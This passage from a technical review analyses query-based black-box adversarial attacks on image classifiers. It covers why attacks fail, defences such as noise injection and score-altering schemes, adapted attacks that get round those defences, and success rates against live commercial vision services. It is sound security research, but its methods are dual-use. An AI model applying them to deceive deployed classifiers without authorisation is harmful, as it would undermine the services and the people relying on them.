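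With a shorter step, SimBA plateaus later. A radius ε allows ε²/s² steps of length s, and each lowers the score by about s times a typical slope, so the largest possible drop is proportional to ε²/s. Halving the step doubles that drop but takes four times as many steps. For targeted l2 attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for a good step length and chose 0.03, which allows about 27,800 steps, or some 40,000 queries out of a budget of 60,000. SimBA failed on 25.5% of images in that test and Square Attack on 33.5%, so SimBA's inability to undo a step evidently did not hinder it much there.

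The list of directions can also cause failures. Guo and colleagues tried single colour values and low-frequency waves, which change the image smoothly. In an example on ResNet-50, 98% of the wave directions lowered the true class's probability when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single values. In targeted attacks, waves cut the median from 7,038 queries to 4,854. But the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the single-value version succeeded on all of them. Guo and colleagues set no fixed radius, so the length limit cannot explain these failures. They suggest that for some images no low-frequency perturbation works.

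*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes an attempt to build a better list from the main patterns in classifiers' gradients. That list clearly beat single colour values but did no better than the waves, and sometimes did slightly worse. With a well-chosen number of frequencies, the waves seem to be about as good as any single fixed list can be.

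SimBA's inability to undo steps may also explain why drift hurts it more than it hurts Square Attack. If an early step raised a class that later falls behind, SimBA cannot undo that step, while Square Attack can recolour the same region. This fits the larger gain from OTS on ResNet-50, though Tariolle and Yger did not test the explanation.

### Which failures would more queries rescue?

Raising the budget is the most direct way to tell slow runs from stuck ones. On ResNet-50, SimBA with an early target succeeded on 70% of images within 10,000 iterations and on about 85% within 15,000, so about half of its failures at the lower limit only needed more iterations. For Square Attack with cross-entropy and no target, the same increase raised success only from 81% to 85%, while changing the loss raised it to 98.7%. Most of those failures were stuck runs, so buying more queries would have gained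 an attacker little.

A budget of 10,000 queries can be far too small for targeted attacks. The Bandit attack's successful targeted runs on Inception-v3 took a median of 18,053 queries under l-infinity. A limit of 10,000 would have made more than half of all its runs fail, although the attack could solve most of the images with more queries.

With 100,000 queries and a radius of 0.05, targeted Square Attack made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label to every one of 1,000 images. Any such perturbation also counts as an untargeted success, so an untargeted attack was feasible on all of those images. With 10,000 queries at the same radius, however, untargeted Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and the Bandit attack on 3.4%. Unless the samples happened to differ in feasibility, a successful perturbation existed for each of those images too, and the attack was either too slow to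 find it or got stuck.

One can also compare attacks on the same image. If any attack succeeds within the radius, the image is feasible, and any other attack that fails on it does so for another reason. If several attacks fail, this only suggests that the image is infeasible, because they may have failed for some other shared reason. Proving infeasibility requires showing that no point within the radius changes the label.

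Smaller radii make infeasible images more common. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a paper on attacks that follow the decision boundary, criticises Square Attack for low success rates at small radii. At 4/255, where the perturbation is barely visible, Square Attack failed on only 0.3% of images on ResNet-50 and 0.5% on VGG-16, but on 5.4% on Inception-v3. At 1/255, no attack in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark succeeded on more than 31% of images. Some of the remaining images must only need more queries, but the success rates alone cannot show how many.

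Adversarial training, or training a classifier on adversarial examples, also pushes images towards the extremes. Tariolle and Yger attacked two classifiers trained this way, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, using 50 images each. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. Neither choosing a target early nor knowing the oracle's target made a significant difference.

They attribute this to the mix of images. On the ordinary ResNet-50, many images took between 100 and 5,000 iterations, the range where a better direction helps. On the hardened one, for most images the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or had not succeeded by the end of the run. The plain attack failed on 22 images and the two targeted versions on 21 each, nearly the same images every time.

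The split is not entirely clean, since 9 or 10 of the 50 images still fell in the middle range. Those are too few to reveal a modest benefit from targeting. Tariolle and Yger call the unsolved images infeasible, but their evidence does not establish this, because all three versions use the same random squares and could get stuck on the same images. The test does rule out drift as the main cause, because an attack with a fixed target cannot drift.

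### The Bandit attack's unexplained failures

The weakest results in Tariolle and Yger's study are the Bandit attack's, at 25% to 49%. An obvious suspect is the query count. They equate one Bandit iteration with one query, but in Ilyas and colleagues' algorithm each round evaluates the loss at two probe points. If Tariolle and Yger used that algorithm, their cap of 5,000 iterations allowed 10,000 queries, the usual budget. The attack then had no shortage of queries compared with other studies, and its iteration counts need doubling before one compares them with Square Attack's. (SimBA had the most generous limit. At 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, its 10,000 iterations come to 14,000 or 15,000 queries.)

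Infeasible images don't explain the failures either. On four of the five classifiers, Square Attack solved all 100 images at the same radius, so a working perturbation existed in each of the 239 plain runs, out of 400, where the Bandit attack failed. On ResNet-50, where the Bandit attack failed on 75% of images, Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack had failed on only 0.3% of its sample at half the radius.

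Most of the Bandit attack's failed runs were probably stuck, so more queries might not have helped much. The attack's censored mean over all five classifiers was 3,254 iterations, with failures counted as 5,000. Since 62.8% of the runs failed, the successful ones must have averaged only about 300 iterations, or 600 queries. If most of the failed runs had just needed more queries, many other runs would probably have succeeded late, raising that average.

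Tariolle and Yger see the lack of any gain from OTS as a sign that gradient estimation already gives the Bandit attack a consistent direction, much as the margin loss does. This is doubtful because, in their own results, the class that OTS chose matched the one the plain Bandit attack eventually reached in only 5% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 35% to 75% for the other two attacks. An attack that moved steadily towards one class should have matched more often. The simpler reading is that something else was stopping the Bandit attack, so even the oracle's target could not help.

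Most of the Bandit attack's failures in Cheng and colleagues' l2 test on VGG-16 must have some cause other than tiling, because the attack succeeded on 94.9% of images with tiling and 94.0% without it. RGF succeeded on 100.0% in the same test while searching on a coarse grid, so restricting the search doesn't have to cause failures. Tiling could still cause some, because an attack that changes whole tiles may be unable to form the perturbation it needs.

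The remaining possible causes are the settings, the code and the gradient estimate that the attack carries from one step to the next. Tariolle and Yger report the radius, the iteration limit and the rule for choosing a target, but not the learning rate, probe length or tile size. In Ma and colleagues' tests at the same radius, the Bandit attack succeeded on 99.4% of images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 94.1% for a TinyImageNet classifier. Those images are smaller, but the fall to 25% on ResNet-50 is large enough to suggest a problem with the settings or the code.

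The few percent of runs that fail in better-tuned tests are harder to explain, though an outdated gradient estimate could cause some of these failures. A researcher with the classifier's weights could check by recording the margin and the cosine between the running estimate v and the true gradient throughout each failed run. A cosine near zero would mean that v no longer tracked the gradient, and resetting v to zero partway through would show whether old corrections were the cause. If the cosine stayed positive and the margin was still falling at query 10,000, the attack was making progress on that image, but too slowly to succeed within the budget.

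## Tests on hardened classifiers

Defences can harden a classifier in two ways. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, so fewer working perturbations exist within the radius. Other defences leave the boundary roughly where it was but make the scores a worse guide to it. If an attack fails against adversarial training, there may be no working perturbation within the radius for that image. Failure against misleading scores is more likely to mean that the attack was slow or stuck.

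### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's local gradients carry little information even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Suppose the margin along some direction stays at 0.90 until the image has moved a distance of 0.5, then drops to −0.20. RGF's usual probe on Inception-v3 is 0.052 long, so it measures a slope of zero and gives the attack no reason to move that way. A change of length 1 in that direction finds the drop with a single query. A bumpy surface also misleads small probes, because they measure the slope of the nearest bump.

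Flat or bumpy patches in the loss can hinder an attack even when it has the model's weights, because an exact gradient describes an even smaller neighbourhood than a probe does. Square Attack makes much larger changes to the input, so it can step over these patches.

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against l-infinity changes. They used the l2 norm instead and allowed the query-only attacks 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier still labelled correctly.

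| Attack | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the weights, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD with the weights, 100 random starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Bandit | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Square | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a radius of 2.0, accuracy was 80.1% under the Bandit attack and 59.8% under PGD with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% under a single run of Square Attack. Most of the images on which PGD failed therefore did have adversarial perturbations within this radius.

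SimBA avoids gradient estimates but moves in small steps, and it did worse than a single run of PGD at every radius. Avoiding gradient estimates is therefore not enough to beat PGD, and the size of Square Attack's moves probably matters more. Gradient masking did not completely stop the Bandit attack, which slightly outperformed PGD with 100 restarts at radii of 2.5 and 3.0.

SignHunter instead fails because it spreads the perturbation evenly over all 784 pixels, so a radius of 2.0 lets each pixel change by only 2/√784, or about 0.07. Madry and colleagues had trained the classifier to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel.

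Square Attack also did well against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two training methods that penalise dissimilar or large raw scores. On MNIST with an l-infinity radius of 0.3, one run of PGD left accuracy at 62.4% and 70.6% on the two classifiers. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to lower accuracy to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries lowered it to 6.1% and 2.6%, while the Bandit attack lowered it to 33.3% and 37.3%.

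### Square Attack in AutoAttack

These results explain why Square Attack became part of AutoAttack, a standard suite for measuring how well classifiers resist attack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, two of Square Attack's inventors, released the suite in 2020. It combines Square Attack with two versions of PGD and an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. Those three use the model's gradients, so masking can make them fail together. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it provides an independent check. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack outperformed the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in the AutoAttack study.

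An evaluator who owns the model can run far more queries than an outside attacker. On Madry and colleagues' classifier, under the l-infinity norm, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%. But it ran 50 times on each image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or up to one million queries per image. Results from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack works with 10,000 queries.

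RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks hardened classifiers using AutoAttack. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked ImageNet classifiers from the leaderboard with 13 black-box methods at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. Even simple adversarial training stopped most of the attacks. The success rate of LGV, which builds its perturbations on a surrogate, fell from 87.4% to 2.2% against a defence from 2020.

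Djilani and colleagues also found that models built to withstand AutoAttack resist black-box attacks better. For Square Attack, this partly follows by definition, because AutoAttack includes it.

Against hardened classifiers, replacing ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones raised success rates by an average of 6.5 percentage points. P-RGF would probably benefit too, because an ordinary surrogate's gradient is likely to match a hardened target's poorly.

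### Defences that alter the input

Some defences change each image before classifying it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a guided denoiser uses a neural network to remove perturbations, and randomisation resizes and pads the image differently each time. Cheng and colleagues attacked one defence of each type, using the same l2 radius and 10,000-query budget as in their ordinary tests. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

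| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RGF | 41.5%, 3,126 | 19.5%, 3,259 | 50.3%, 3,569 |
| RGF on a coarse grid | 70.4%, 2,828 | 54.9%, 2,819 | 83.7%, 2,230 |
| P-RGF | 61.4%, 2,419 | 60.4%, 2,153 | 51.4%, 2,858 |
| P-RGF on a coarse grid | 81.1%, 2,120 | 82.3%, 1,816 | 89.6%, 1,784 |

The first two defences, compression and randomisation, protected Inception-v3. Plain RGF succeeds on the undefended model 97.7% of the time. Compression more than halved that rate, and randomisation cut it to a fifth. Combining the coarse grid with a surrogate raised the success rate to 81.1% against compression and 82.3% against randomisation.

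The grid and the surrogate help against the defence because they make the measured score differences larger. The defence disturbs the scores by about as much as before, so larger differences are easier to detect. This benefit hardly matters on an undefended model. A random direction on a grid of 7,500 unknowns is up to six times as steep as one among 268,203, if the grid contains most of the gradient. A surrogate direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.05 is about 26 times as steep as a typical random direction.

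The same reasoning may explain why NES, which usually does worse than RGF, did better against compression (47.3%) and randomisation (23.2%). NES probes each direction from both sides, which doubles the score difference but halves the number of directions it can try. When the disturbance is large, this doubles the squared cosine for the same number of queries. Against the denoiser, which adds no randomness, NES was again slightly behind RGF, at 48.0%.

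Cheng and colleagues did not test the Bandit attack or Square Attack on these defences.

### Noise in the scores

Randomisation makes the returned scores noisy, and a defender can also add noise deliberately. RGF is very sensitive to this noise because it divides a small score difference by σ, which magnifies any error in that difference.

Suppose the gradient has length one and each returned score has a random error of about 0.001. With a probe length σ of 0.052 on Inception-v3, the true difference between two scores is typically 0.0001, while the error in that difference is about 0.0014. Dividing both by σ gives a true slope of 0.0019 with an error of 0.027. The squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient falls by a factor of about 200, so RGF would need roughly 200 times as many probes to estimate the gradient's direction equally well.

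Square Attack only checks which of two losses is lower. With the same noise, this comparison is almost never wrong when a square lowers the margin by 0.02, but it is wrong about 36% of the time when a square lowers it by 0.0005. Noise therefore harms the attack most late in a run, when the squares are small.

Square Attack compares each new proposal with the lowest loss it has recorded, so a single reading that is far too low by chance can make it reject good squares for the rest of the run.

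### Random Noise Defense

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. Let ν be the typical noise per colour value and μ the typical change per colour value in the attacker's probe. For gradient estimators, their bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

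(ν/μ + √2/2)²

Compared with no noise, noise the same size as the probe raises this bound almost sixfold, and noise ten times the probe size raises it about 230-fold. Cheng and colleagues' RGF probes change a typical value by 0.0001, so even a modest ν of 0.01 would be 100 times the probe size.

For random search, Qin and colleagues bound the probability that noise reverses a comparison:

P(wrong decision) ≤ 2L₀ν√d / |h|

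Here h is the true change in the loss, d is the number of colour values, and L₀ is an upper limit on how fast the loss can change as the image changes. The bound grows with the noise and shrinks as the improvement gets larger.

Fu and colleagues correctly object that a defender needs lower bounds, and these are upper bounds. Raising the upper bound on the attacker's queries does not guarantee that the attacker will need more. The second bound is also too loose to be useful. On Inception-v3 with ν = 0.01 and L₀ = 1, it exceeds 100% for any change in the loss smaller than 10. The case for the defence therefore depends on its experiments.

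Qin and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, tuning each attack to the defence. The last three columns give failure rates.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise, ν = 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
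| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise hurt the Bandit attack most and Square Attack least. The Bandit attack's two probe points lie very close together, which probably makes their score difference especially easy to swamp. Adversarial training was more effective than noise alone against NES and slightly more effective against Square Attack, but it cost 13 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. (On such models, most images fall either quickly or not at all.)

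The two defences together made Square Attack fail more than twice as often as either did alone. A likely reason is that each square lowers the margin less on a hardened model, so the same noise hides more of the improvements.

An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated answers, but this leaves fewer queries for making progress. In a separate ImageNet test with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% and the Bandit attack's from 60.4% to 49.0%. The failure rate of NES rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, and fell only to 69.1% even with ten times the budget.

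### Three defences from 2026

Later defences change the returned scores but not the label, so accuracy on unattacked images stays the same. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet before and after each defence is added, with an l-infinity radius of 0.05 and attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Classifier | Query budget | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | not tested | 98.4% to 27.7% |
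| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 99.6% to 27.5% | 100% to 48.5% |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 76.5% to 21.9% | 97.9% to 33.8% |

The budgets differ by a factor of ten and the classifiers differ too, so the table cannot rank the defences.

**Dashed Line Defense.** Fu and colleagues divide the range of possible margins into intervals and cut each interval into narrow strips. In alternate strips, the reported margin either falls with the true one or rises as the true one falls. With their usual settings, the intervals are 6 units of raw score long, and three nearby images could give these readings:

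| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 5.23 |
| 4.8 | 0.36 |

If the attack's current image is the first one, it will reject both of the better ones. It will accept only changes that raise the true margin, unless a square changes the label outright.

Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often attacks succeed against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. Let p be the probability that the reported margin falls when the true margin falls. If the image starts at least one interval of length τ from the boundary and no step changes the margin by more than e, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p raised to the power (τ − e)/e, rounded down. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, this limit is 0.05% for steps of 0.5 but 25% for steps of 2. Large steps can jump over the traps, which may be one reason Square Attack still succeeded on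 27.7% of images.

The defence needs almost no computation, but it can shift the reported margin by up to 6 units, which makes the confidence scores much less useful.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the raw scores by a new random number m for each query. A positive m preserves the order of the classes but changes the ratio between any two probabilities from r to r^m. If two classes have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the true margin is 0.40, but the attacker sees about 0.21 when m is 0.5 and 0.85 when m is 3.

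The strongest version draws m from between 0.5 and 1,000. Most draws are so large that the top class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, which leaves the attacker with little more than the label. The calibration results support this. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the defence raised calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, from 2.7% to 4.5%. The classifier is wrong on 4.5% of images, so this is the calibration error one would expect if its confidence were always close to 100%.

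Against the defended ImageNet classifier, Square Attack's successful runs took a mean of only 14 queries. Half of its runs on an undefended ResNet-50 end within 11 queries, so the defence mainly stops runs that need useful scores for longer. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries lifted success only from 44.5% to 46.2%. The defence does not move the decision boundary, so attacking each image is as feasible as before and the failed runs are stuck. Dashtbani and colleagues instead take the small increase as a sign of genuine robustness.

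**Gradient Confusion**, a defence by Javeri and colleagues, calculates the true gradient of the margin for each query, then chooses probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far away from it as possible, subject to a cap on the total change. The exact problem is too hard to solve for every query, so the defence uses an approximation. It keeps the top class the same and adds about 15% to the running time. The total change in the probabilities averages 0.58, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling.

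On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1,000 queries, the defence cut the Bandit attack's success rate from 98.0% to 28.1% and Square Attack's from 99.4% to 30.7%. Javeri and colleagues attribute these drops to the angle between the apparent and true gradients. For random search with small steps, they prove that the rate of wrong decisions is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, minus a correction that grows with step size.

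The measured angles look too small to explain the whole effect. They averaged 25 to 28 degrees during Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.9 and a minimum error rate of about 15% before the correction. RGF succeeds on ordinary classifiers even though its estimates have a cosine of only 0.014. One possible explanation is that the defence solves a separate problem for every query, so its outputs may jump between neighbouring images and act like noise. The successful Square Attack runs again ended early, after an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 without the defence.

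### Do the defences withstand adapted attacks?

The main objection to all of these defences is that success against known attacks is weak evidence of success against attacks designed with the defence in mind. For example, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a score-altering defence from 2022, makes the reported margin rise in places where the true margin falls. An attacker can sometimes get past this by searching in the opposite direction.

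Adapting Square Attack made it more effective in tests by two groups. In Fu and colleagues' test on WideResNet-50, it cut accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2% under one version of AAA, and from 52.4% to 36.8% under a version meant to resist adapted attacks. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4% on a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by the more resistant version.

Tuning the attack also matters against Random Noise Defense. On ResNet-50 with ν = 0.02, Square Attack failed on 24.6% of images when Dashtbani and colleagues ran it with standard settings, and on 10.1% when Qin and colleagues tuned it to the defence.

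The papers proposing the 2026 defences also report tests against adapted attacks. Fu and colleagues argue that their broken pattern misleads searches in both directions. The best of their three adapted versions of Square Attack, which sometimes keeps an apparently worse image, lowered accuracy on the defended WideResNet-50 from 72.3% to 60.9%. They present this as the worst case for their defence. However, the same attack left accuracy at 58.1% on the undefended classifier, where ordinary Square Attack leaves 1.6%. The adapted attack was therefore weak even without the defence, which added less than three percentage points of protection against it. A better adapted attack could bring accuracy well below 60.9%.

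Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker could cancel the randomness in their defense by collecting enough repeated answers, but argue that this takes more queries and makes the attack easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 36.3% of images without averaging and 42.5% when it averaged ten answers. In a separate test with 100 answers, it succeeded on 73.2%.

Javeri and colleagues correctly reply that averaging cannot remove a distortion that is the same every time, but their experiment is a weak test of other adaptations. On ViT-B/16, their two adapted attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, while ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%. They still report 30.1% as the worst case.

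None of the three 2026 defences protects against an attacker who uses only the label, because all three leave the label unchanged. Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both acknowledge this limitation.

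## Attacks that see only labels or partial scores, and tests on live services

Some services return only labels. Google Photos, for example, tags pictures without giving scores, as Ilyas and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper on limited queries.

### Why the three attacks lose their signal

With label-only access, the attacker's loss has only two values, one for the original label and one for any other. A typical RGF probe on Inception-v3 changes the margin about as much as moving the image 0.0001 directly towards the decision boundary. The image in the earlier example was 3.28 from the boundary, more than 30,000 times as far. Almost every probe therefore returns the original label, so the measured slopes and the gradient estimate are zero. The Bandit attack's two probes also return the same label, so its running estimate v stays at its starting value of zero.

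Square Attack makes much larger changes, but a single square rarely changes the label, so the attack measures no improvement, rejects the square and returns to its striped starting image. It would still succeed whenever the stripes alone were enough, as they were for at least half the images on VGG-16 at an l-infinity radius of 0.05. But it could no longer build up a perturbation from many small gains.

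Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can flip them. Label-only attacks therefore usually work in the opposite direction from score-based ones. They start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it closer to the original, as Zheng and colleagues describe.

### Applying RGF to a distance

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to get a continuous number out of labels. They search over directions instead of images, and give each direction θ a score:

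g(θ) = the smallest distance λ at which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a different label

If an image has two colour values, and its label changes when three times the change in the first value plus the change in the second reaches 6, the boundary is 2.00 away along the direction (1, 0). Tilting the direction to (1, 0.1) reduces the distance to 1.95, while (1, −0.1) increases it to 2.08. At a distance of 1, the label would be the same in all three directions, but an attacker can compare the boundary distances to choose which way to turn.

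RGF can then work on g as it does on a margin, using 20 small random changes to θ per estimate. The distance usually varies smoothly even when the classifier's output jumps, so the method also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

No single query returns g, so the attacker first has to bracket the boundary by moving in or out from the last known distance, 1% at a time, until the label changes. A binary search then halves the bracket until it is narrow enough. If the boundary is about 5 away, the bracket is about 0.05 wide, and ten halvings narrow it to about 0.00005. Bracketing takes at least two queries, so each distance takes at least 12. A step that measures g for twenty random directions and the current one would therefore take at least 252 queries, compared with 21 if the service returned scores. A budget of 10,000 queries would allow fewer than 40 of these steps,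 and the search for a good step length takes further queries.

A rougher binary search would save little. The slope formula divides by the size of the random nudge, 0.005, so it multiplies any error in the distance by 200. Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that if the distances are accurate enough and the boundary is smooth, the number of steps needed to reach a small gradient grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it does for RGF with exact function values. But this result limits only the number of steps, and each step now takes many more queries.

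### What the missing scores cost

Cheng, Le and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images. They set no fixed radius, so every attack succeeded on every image, and they compared how close each adversarial image was to the original. Their label-only baseline was the Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary.

| Attack | Mean queries | Mean l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
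| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| RGF on the distance | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| RGF on the distance | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| RGF on the distance | 237,342 | 3.11 |
| C&W, which uses the weights | n/a | 1.94 |

The advantage over the Boundary Attack was clear on ImageNet, but in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack got slightly closer to the original image with about 140,000 queries.

Their tables include no score-based attack. On a ResNet-50 at an l2 radius of 5, Square Attack took a mean of 616 queries and the Bandit attack took 939. The label-only attack took about 127,000 queries, some 200 times as many as Square Attack, to reach an average distance of 4.71. This comparison is rough because the image samples differ and some of the label-only attack's images are still beyond a distance of 5.

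The gap has since narrowed considerably, at least for untargeted l-infinity attacks. RayS, a label-only method, doesn't estimate gradients and applies something like Square Attack's rule to the distance from the decision boundary. It changes every colour value by plus or minus the same amount, flips the signs in one block at a time, and keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared RayS with a later variant, ADBA, and their own DPAttack, which starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies. On 200 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50, a radius of 0.05 and a budget of 3,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 97.5% with a mean of 431 queries, ADBA on 99.0% with 236, and DPAttack on 100% with 180.

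With full scores, Square Attack averaged 73 queries at the same radius. HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary from random probes, succeeded on only 23.0% of the images in the same label-only test. Random search thus seems to beat gradient estimation under l-infinity with or without scores.

### Partial scores

Many services return scores for only a few top classes. An untargeted attack can still lower the true class's score. But if the service shows only the top class, the attacker can't see the score of the highest-scoring other class to compute the margin, which makes class drift harder to avoid.

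A targeted attack is harder because the target class usually isn't in the list. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from a photograph of the target class. Their attack alternates between moving that photograph closer to the original image and using NES to raise the target's score, keeping the target in the list throughout.

When only labels are available, the attack replaces the missing score with a measure of stability. It adds random noise to 50 copies of the current image and counts how many keep the target label. An image deep inside the target's region keeps the label under most of this noise, while one near the edge loses it more often. NES then uses the fraction of copies that keep the label as a score.

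They tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an l-infinity radius of 0.05, using 1,000 images for the first two rows below and 100 for the last.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding all but one score multiplied the median query count by about four, and hiding the last one multiplied it by another 54. The attack uses 50 queries to replace each missing score, which probably explains most of the second increase.

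Square Attack can also be adapted to partial scores. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, describes a version that starts from the target class, as NES does. The review compared this version with NES in targeted attacks, using only the top class's score and up to 100,000 queries, and Square Attack did much better. However, SignFlip, which uses only the label, beat both most of the time.

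### From one skier to comparative tests

The 2018 paper also included the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. The service returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that did not add up to one, and Google did not publish the full set of labels. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They used a radius of 0.1, twice that of their main tests. They showed one image and gave no query count, so this showed that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would work or how many queries it would need.

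A year later, Guo and colleagues ran SimBA on 50 images against the same service. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three labels, and 70% of the attacks succeeded with 5,000 queries per image.

Three later papers each compared several score-based attacks on a live service, with a limit of 500 queries per image. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) used Google Cloud Vision and aimed to change the top label. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) and *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) used Imagga, another labelling service, and aimed to remove the top three labels. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

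| Service and year | Images | NES | P-RGF | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 10 | 70%, 245 | 50%, 324 | not tested | not tested |
| Imagga, 2020 | 20 | 30%, 373 | 45%, 194 | 50%, 178 | not tested |
| Imagga, 2023 | 100 | 44%, 35 | not tested | not tested | 49%, 51 |

None of these tests includes plain RGF, and none includes both the Bandit attack and Square Attack. No published study appears to compare all three on one live service.

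The small samples make even the comparisons within a row uncertain. On Imagga in 2020, the Bandit attack succeeded on 10 of 20 images and P-RGF on 9. The Bandit attack's true success rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. The five-image difference between Square Attack and NES in 2023, out of 100 images, could also easily be due to chance.

NES is not a reliable link between the two Imagga tests, because its mean fell from 373 queries to 35 even though the service, query limit and goal were the same. The service may have become easier to attack between the tests. However, the means for three other attacks in both papers fell only by factors of 1.4 to 2.8, so the settings or code for NES probably changed too.

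The surrogate-based methods did best in all three tests. The 2019 paper's own attack, TREMBA, searches the internal representation of an image generator trained on surrogates, and it succeeded on 9 of the 10 images. CGAttack succeeded on 85% in the 2020 test. In the 2023 test, giving Square Attack a starting perturbation learned from surrogates raised its success rate from 49% to 69% and cut its median query count from 15.5 to one. At least half of those successes therefore came from the starting perturbation, before Square Attack had tried any squares. The surrogates and generators were trained on ImageNet, and the test images also came from ImageNet, so the surrogates might help less with other photographs.

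### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures are for label-only attacks. Liu and colleagues tested ADBA and DPAttack on four services with an l-infinity radius of 0.05:

| Service | ADBA: success, mean queries | DPAttack: success, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83%, 105 | 100%, 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53%, 28 | 100%, 19 |
| Tencent | 33%, 26 | 75%, 20 |
| Baidu | 65%, 26 | 90%, 20 |

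Square Attack with scores succeeded only 49% of the time on Imagga, but these results don't show that labels are more useful than scores, because changing one top label is much easier than removing three. In the skier demonstration, Google's list had "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%, and swapping those two would count as changing the top label.

A service's mistakes on unaltered images can also inflate success rates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that Alibaba's service labelled 81.3% of unaltered test images correctly, Huawei's 64.3%, Baidu's 48.5% and Tencent's 47.0%. If a researcher counted every wrong label from Tencent's service as a success, without first removing the images it mislabelled unaltered, an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed 53% of the time.

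Other recent tests provide little evidence about query search. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on 50 images against Baidu's service, but its attack starts with a perturbation made with a surrogate model, and many images changed label before the queries ran out. *GreedyPixel* (2025) shows a score-based attack lowering the correct class's confidence on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition, sometimes to zero, but the evidence is example images, which give no success rate.

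### What a live test leaves unknown

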